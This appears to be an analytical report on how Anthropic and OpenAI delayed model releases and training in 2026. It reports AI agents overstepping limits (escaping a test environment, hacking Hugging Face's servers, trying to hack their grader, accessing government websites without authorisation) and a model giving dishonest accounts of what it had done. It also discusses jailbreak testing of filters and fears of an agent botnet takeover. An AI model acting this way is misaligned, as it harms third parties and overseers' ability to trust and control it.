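Competition may still have made Anthropic hurry. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A week later, the company said it had wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, even if the filters blocked too much. A company with no close rival would have had less reason to accept such crude filters, but customer demand could explain the hurry just as well.

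Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report from around the end of April that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access, for reasons of national security. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government before the expansion in June. The slow expansion of access until then may therefore not have been entirely Anthropic's choice.

### Whether the safeguards were ready

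In April, Anthropic said that before a general release it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a less capable Opus model. It did not publish a measurable standard for the safeguards to meet.

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards. It repeated this on 2 June and added that such safeguards were hard to build because defenders and attackers can make the same request. One week later, it announced that its safeguards were robust enough.

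Anthropic more likely gave up on precision for the time being than made a breakthrough in those seven days, since it says it had been improving the filters for months. A filter that blocks nearly everyone who asks about hacking doesn't have to distinguish defenders from attackers. Anthropic also blocked most questions about biology and chemistry. It reported that the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so most customers would seldom notice them. Security specialists and biologists would run into them constantly, and for them the wait continued until they got into one of the vetted programmes.

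Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a general method of defeating the filters, and did not find one. However, the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic expects that some jailbreaks will always exist and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to notice in time. It therefore began to keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for attacks spread over many requests.

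Anthropic's safety reason for ending the delay is therefore better documented than OpenAI's for ending DALL-E 2's waiting list. But Anthropic both set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

### Cost, capacity and publicity

Some people suspected that Anthropic restricted the release because it was short of computing power. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, noted on 7 May that this suspicion was growing as Anthropic's services became unreliable and outside tests made the model look less dangerous. Anthropic maintained that its only reason was safety. Adepu, in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, reports that OpenAI told investors the delay was due to a lack of computing power, a claim OpenAI had an obvious interest in making.

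The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic's leaked draft called the model expensive to run. The June release is also consistent with it. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of the price of Mythos Preview, which suggests that Anthropic had found a much cheaper way to provide similar abilities. Even then, Anthropic included Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay for what they used until there was enough capacity.

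But a shortage of capacity does not explain why Anthropic restricted access the way it did. A company with too few computers can charge a high price to limit demand. Anthropic already charged a high price, yet it turned away customers who would have paid it and gave away usage worth up to $100 million. It also kept blocking cybersecurity requests after releasing the cheaper model to the public. Cost probably limited how widely Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview in April, and may have made the decision easier, but Anthropic chose who got access on safety grounds.

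Publicity is harder to assess as a motive because the announcement brought Anthropic so much of it. Willison, an independent software developer, wrote that day that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement, but he thought the caution was justified here. Maintainers of widely used software were already reporting a sudden rise in good AI-written reports of security flaws, and Willison traced the OpenBSD repair to a line of code about 27 years old. The model's jump in ability to exploit flaws was also real. Anthropic may have welcomed the attention, and its claims about finding flaws went further than the public evidence, but it did not invent a danger to advertise an ordinary model.

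Another commercial motive for withholding a model is to protect it from imitators. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that American developers spend enormous sums on models that mainly Chinese competitors then distil and offer almost free. Distillation is harder when the public can't use the model. Anthropic evidently cares about this problem, because Fable 5's filters also look for distillation attempts. Anthropic presents these filters as a safety measure, since a copy might lack safeguards, but they protect its revenue equally well.

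### How much Anthropic risked by waiting

Anthropic estimated in April that a rival would arrive in six months at the earliest. On the figures in the opening illustration, a leader six months ahead can wait two months, about as long as this delay lasted, without losing any of its time alone on the market. By that estimate, Anthropic was risking very little of its time in the lead.

Anthropic's revenue was also growing fast without the model. The company kept selling its Opus models and released new ones during the spring. The restricted release also brought some commercial benefits, since many of the world's largest technology companies were learning to use Mythos Preview while Anthropic paid for their usage.

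Amodei has said that withholding Mythos Preview hurt Anthropic commercially. For part of the spring, OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public while Anthropic held back a model stronger than any it offered publicly. The delay was also riskier than Anthropic had expected, because GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview within weeks. Anthropic did not respond by opening Mythos Preview to everyone, which counts in its favour. But the sacrifice was moderate, and Anthropic spent much of the delay working on filters it needed to sell a model of this class at all.

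### A discretionary delay

The duty in Appendix A to delay when clearly ahead did not apply, because Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of the policy's threshold for automated research. The model had improved on its predecessors by more than usual, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI's help with its research. It said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Anthropic also said in a footnote to the system card that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from" the policy's requirements.

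If Mythos Preview had met the definition, Anthropic would have struggled to deny that it had a lead, given its public estimate of 6 to 18 months. The reports about GPT-5.5 three weeks later would then have given Anthropic reason to believe it no longer had one, which would have ended its duty to delay. The clause might therefore have required a shorter delay than the one Anthropic chose voluntarily.

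The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks once it deployed a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the discussion came too late, because there is evidence that launch partners had the model before 7 April. The dispute shows a problem with restricted release, which is that a company can regard a model as unreleased while dozens of large organisations are already using it.

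Nolan (2026) reported on 9 June, in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that Anthropic had announced Fable 5. The US government later issued an export control directive that suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic apologised to its customers and worked to restore the service. The government then lifted the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for a group of American organisations. Fable 5 also returned. Unlike Anthropic's own restriction of Mythos Preview, this delay came from a government and affected models that Anthropic had already judged safe to provide. Anthropic could not end it by finishing a repair or deciding that it had lost its lead.

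## Delays with close competitors, September to December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model when neither company was clearly ahead of the other. They had released their best models within two days of each other at the start of September. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been about to launch. In November, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model. These decisions suggest that a company does not need a capability lead to hold back a model.

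| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into the servers of Hugging Face during a test |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it is slowing its training of new models |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace of development |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra |
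| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research |
| 30 November | Amodei announces that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model |

### OpenAI's summer

Both decisions followed an incident in July, when some of OpenAI's AI systems got out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which runs the world's largest online collection of AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as a swarm of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). They attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their performance, but the damage was small.

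On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused work on training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, attributed the change to the break-in and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

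OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger safeguards, including new monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of this monitoring at about 20%.

In late September, after the release, OpenAI disclosed that agents had again gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the company then paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a week later.

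### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had meant to launch the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, interviewed Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse than its predecessor in two respects:

- It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done.
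- It went beyond what users had authorised. It pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

The model was also better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. Its improved ability to complete tasks is probably connected with the second fault, because a model that has learned to keep going when it meets an obstacle may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) quotes a statement in which Jain described a trade-off between keeping the model within the scope of its task and "avoiding laziness" when the task became difficult.

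News reports disagreed about whether this was a delay. Associated Press called it one, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release the model. Ray's account is more accurate, because OpenAI planned to put its effort into later models, one of which, GPT-6.2 Astra, it released in November. For customers, however, it amounted to a delay of two months at most, since they had to wait until November for a better Astra model instead of getting one in October.

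OpenAI had an almost finished product with a launch date, and it immediately gave a safety reason for the delay. Both facts make the evidence better than it is for GPT-4. Jain's account also implies a rough standard that a new model should be at least as honest and obedient as the one it replaces.

### A recent flagship in place of a lead

OpenAI had no capability lead to protect it, at least over public models. But GPT-6 Astra was only 25 days old when OpenAI cancelled its successor, and it was in high demand. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. Since OpenAI was already turning customers away, it had little to lose by not launching a better model.

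OpenAI's recent flagship therefore gave it some of the freedom to wait that a large lead would have given it. Customers of a company that is far ahead have nowhere better to go, while OpenAI's customers had no strong reason to leave yet. By waiting, OpenAI gave up a chance to move ahead of Anthropic, but it did not fall behind.

Having the flagship model protects a developer less than a real lead does, and for less time. A lead lasts until a rival can build something comparable, which took about eleven months in GPT-4's case. The flagship's protection ends once a rival sells something clearly better, and since early 2024 the median time at the top of Epoch AI's index has been about seven weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived before this was much of a problem for OpenAI, so nobody knows whether the company would have held back GPT-6.1 Astra for half a year while Anthropic sold a much stronger model.

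OpenAI cancelled one model in the GPT-6.1 series but kept bringing out others. Its dated list of publications, *Safety*, includes a report of 26 October on GPT-6.1 Terra. By early November the company was also advertising GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Incidents, liability and product quality

The summer's incidents explain the cancellation better than OpenAI's market position does. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers in July and visited government websites without permission by September. Giving millions of people a new model that was even more inclined to exceed its instructions would have made this problem worse. The timing also mattered, because Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's annual developer conference the day after the announcement, and Greg Brockman was expected at a White House meeting on AI the same day. Releasing the model and then having to explain another break-in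 would have been very embarrassing.

Legal liability was probably another reason to delay, although OpenAI did not mention it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that existing law holds companies responsible for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. Once OpenAI's own researchers had recorded that the model exceeded its authority, the company could hardly have argued later that it had no warning.

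Both faults also made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product. A programmer who leaves an agent to work overnight needs a truthful report in the morning, and doesn't want the agent to have signed up for an outside service. The cancellation differs from most of the earlier delays because almost all customers want a model that follows instructions, while few ask for one that refuses more requests about weapons. OpenAI's commercial interest and its safety concerns were more closely aligned than usual, so the decision is weaker evidence of what the company would give up for safety alone.

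Even so, OpenAI gave up something, because it had a launch date a few weeks away and a model that was better at long tasks, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic compete on. In 2024, it had given its testers one week with GPT-4o before a launch party it had already announced.

In November OpenAI described its new procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides them into research, internal use and public release, and acknowledged that the stricter requirements were slowing its releases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* adds that OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools, having learned from the July break-in that isolating a very capable model is not enough. These requirements apply however close Anthropic is, but OpenAI set them itself and can change them. Kate Devlin of King's College London complained, in Sunil's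 article, that technology companies, not regulators, still decide what is safe. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal who wants a pause in AI development, welcomed the cancellation but was no less worried, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will misbehave.

### Amodei's case for a slower pace

By then, the heads of both companies were arguing for a general slowdown. Siddiqui's article describes a staff meeting where Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers. A day later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, according to *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* (Chen, 2026).

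Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents might do if they were more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

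He had not favoured a pause in 2023, when many people called for one, because he thought developers could have done little with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone in earnest or to act coherently in the world, so researchers could not learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now that researchers could, he thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

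The plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei argued that developers would not lose commercial advantage by coordinating their pace, but added that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult without government support. So in September he was not proposing that Anthropic slow down alone.

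### What Anthropic postponed

The second essay, published on 30 November, went further. It stated that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, and had therefore moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the central passage in full.

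Reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and ABC News described a delay to training, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that correctly specified pre-training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported a delay to the release. The confusion is understandable because Amodei's essay mentions several restrictions at once.

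| What Anthropic held back | Purpose | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of its next model | Better security for the weights and better alignment | At least six weeks, until January |
| General release of new frontier models | Better classifiers against misuse | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, monitoring and controls | While this work continued |
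| Use of new frontier models to develop later ones | An experiment in slowing AI-driven research | Two weeks for each model |

The second of these is a release delay in the ordinary sense. Amodei wrote that some launches were pushed back because the filters did not meet the standard that more capable models require. The six weeks apply only to pre-training, and no finished model was held back during that time.

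The dates allow a rough estimate of the original schedule. If the delay lasts exactly six weeks, Anthropic had planned to begin pre-training between 20 and 30 November, since six weeks from those dates is 1 and 11 January. If it had planned to begin earlier in November, the delay is longer than six weeks.

Amodei said no security incident, or credible suspicion of one, had caused the delay. He also said Anthropic would extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company has not published a test that its security or alignment must pass, so its leaders will decide whether progress is satisfactory.

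### Delaying training and delaying release

Postponing training, unlike holding back a finished model, leaves a company and its researchers without the model during the delay. Suppose a leader needs six months from the start of pre-training to produce a model, and a rival will finish a comparable one in month 10. These figures are invented, and the example ignores imitation.

| | No delay | Finished model held back for two months | Pre-training starts two months late |
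|---|---|---|---|
| Leader finishes its model | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 8 |
| Leader releases it | Month 6 | Month 8 | Month 8 |
| Rival finishes its model | Month 10 | Month 10 | Month 10 |
| Leader's capability lead | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months |

Customers get the model in month 8 in both of the last two columns, so they would not notice a difference. But a leader that holds back a finished model earns its income two months later and is still four months ahead, while one that starts pre-training late has used up half its lead, and its next model will also be late unless it makes up the time.

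Delaying training also protects against more risks than delaying release. Holding back a finished model keeps the public from misusing it, but someone could still steal the weights, or the model could misbehave inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Delaying training avoids these risks because there is no finished model to steal or run. It makes sense to improve the security around the weights before pre-training begins, because even the first saved versions are worth stealing and lack the safety training that comes later.

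By Amodei's figures, the sacrifice looks large. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a few months means three, six weeks is almost half of the lead over an American rival and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over a Chinese one.

All this assumes that nothing else happens during the delay, but Anthropic did not say it was stopping research. Its researchers can spend the six weeks improving the methods and data for the run, testing ideas on small models, or doing more post-training on existing ones. The model that begins training in January should then be somewhat better than the one that would have begun in November. Lifland's group has modelled the effect and estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two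 to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. Lifland considers the two-week waiting period more important. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

The waiting period slows progress more than a postponed training run does because it applies to every new model. Progress accelerates because each model helps to build the next, and the waiting period interrupts that process each time, while a postponed run interrupts it only once and only partly.

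These estimates and Amodei's description can both be right. A company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers in those six weeks, even if its research is only days behind. A delay in training shortens a company's lead by the full length of the delay only if its research stops too. If Lifland is right, Anthropic gave up much less than six weeks of its lead.

### The threshold and the clause on leads

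Twenty days before Amodei's announcement, Anthropic said that it met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. Appendix A of the policy requires a delay if Anthropic has a model that meets this threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

The statement followed an assessment published on 5 November by METR, which Anthropic had invited to look at internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that much of the increase came from the help of AI, ABC News reported. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers.

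The threshold describes a doubled rate, but METR's estimate covers only tasks with clear goals, and the policy also requires considering whether the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic based its statement on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. It did not concede that its current models had already crossed the threshold. This makes little difference for Appendix A, since the first condition also covers a model that Anthropic will have soon. The company has probably met that condition, unless "soon" has a narrower meaning than it appears to.

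METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so a doubling of its speed does not by itself give it a lead over competitors. If every rival has also doubled its speed, they are all as close together as before, and Amodei wrote in September that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry. If only Anthropic has doubled its speed, its lead is growing quickly, since a company that starts level with a rival and moves twice as fast will be six months of ordinary progress ahead after half a year. The redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks it knows something useful that others don't, but they don't show how far ahead this puts it.

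Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whether it has a significant lead as its policy defines the term. The closest statement is Amodei's remark that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The remark is general and allows for exceptions. But a company that believed it would find it hard to claim clear evidence that no rival would soon have a comparable model, so on this reading Anthropic's duty to delay has not begun.

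The duty that applies when competitors are close probably hasn't begun either. It begins only when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the danger. After the events at OpenAI that summer, Anthropic could hardly have had that evidence.

Anthropic has therefore probably delayed its model under the sentence in its policy that leaves it free to pause in other circumstances. Amodei's passage on the delay supports this, because he describes the decision as proactive and does not cite the clause on leads. The terms of the delay don't match the clause either. Appendix A would have made Anthropic wait until it could make a strong argument for safety or no longer believed it was well ahead. Amodei instead gave an earliest date and promised to review progress.

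Amodei attributed the delay to a new, higher standard and did not say that the threshold had caused it. The timing suggests a connection with the threshold, however, since the next model is presumably one of the future models Anthropic had in mind on 10 November.

### How much the delay cost Anthropic

Like OpenAI in September, Anthropic had recent products to sell, having released version 5.2 of its Mythos-class models in November. It had also just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, so postponing the run did not threaten its finances. Its shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day of the announcement, though the rise may have had other causes.

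Anthropic also knew that OpenAI had slowed down. OpenAI had announced pauses in training in August and September and had cancelled a model. RogerDearnaley, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, estimated that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its safety problems as Anthropic was now giving up. If that is right, the two companies' relative positions at the end of the year were roughly the same as if neither had waited. Two close competitors can then delay with less risk than either would face alone, even without a signed agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a company benefits from slowing down when it can expect its rival to do the same. Here the matching delays were partly accidental, because OpenAI paused after its agents had misbehaved and had no assurance that Anthropic would follow.

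Another commenter, Archimedes, suspected that Anthropic was not sacrificing anything. It might have just finished pre-training other models and been about to use its computers for post-training anyway, in which case the delay would be a normal gap in its schedule, described more favorably. This is possible, since a company short of computing power can use chips that are not busy with pre-training to do post-training, run experiments or serve customers.

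On the other hand, Amodei publicly gave a specific start and a specific reason, shortly after his company had sold shares. If his account were false, many employees would know, and any of them could expose it. Outsiders may also be able to check. Johnson reports that METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have employee-like access at Anthropic. They could find out when the company had originally scheduled the run, what it did with the computers in the meantime, and whether security around the weights had improved by January. So far, Amodei's statement is the only evidence that Anthropic postponed a run it would otherwise have started.

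The six-week delay is short by the standard Amodei set in September, when he hoped for an extra year or two. Six weeks may be enough to finish particular security measures, but it is too short for the kind of alignment research he described.

### What Amodei wants from governments

Amodei does not think Anthropic can gain that year or two by waiting on its own. He still regards stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants laws that would slow all American developers together. His outline has five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI-driven research, and a rule to pace the most advanced models.

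The speed limit is a longer version of the waiting period that Anthropic is trying out. For 60 to 90 days at first, a developer could not use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. The pacing rule would block developers from training or deploying a model above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas and leave companies liable for harm even when they had complied with the federal law.

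Under the pacing rule, every American developer would have to do roughly what Anthropic says it is doing now, and none would lose ground to another by obeying. Amodei is open to both this rule and a limit on the computing power that companies may use for research, but he prefers the pacing rule because it rewards companies that improve their safeguards quickly. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power. The pacing rule requires somebody to judge whether safeguards are good enough, and Lifland points out that the science of assessing these risks is too immature to settle disputes about that. A limit on computing power slows a developer down whether or not anyone can tell that its model is safe. Lifland still agrees that the government should have the power to block a model, because that is better than trusting companies to judge their own.

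### How others responded

OpenAI published its own proposal at about the same time. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold should be or how a company would pass. It argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and said its own pause in training and evaluation had set it back competitively.

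OpenAI and Anthropic thus agree that restraint should be shared, and each has now accepted some delay without an agreement. Among other developers, Elon Musk, the head of xAI, supported Amodei's September plan, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, dismissed the need for a coordinated slowdown. A competitor that considers a slowdown unnecessary has no reason to hold back its own work during the six-week delay.

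Critics who want more caution were divided about how much credit Anthropic deserved. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with Amodei's positions on liability and state laws. But he argued that Anthropic's idea of good practice is still badly inadequate, so setting an example does not justify racing to stay ahead. He added that Amodei himself admits a company can also set an example from second place. If so, Anthropic could let competitors gain more than six weeks on it and keep much of its influence.

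Officials had said little about the delay itself by 6 December. The White House had signed a voluntary accord with AI companies on 29 September that, as Amodei notes, recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On 3 December the White House announced that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority, which his party won in November. The new Congress meets in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether to begin training.
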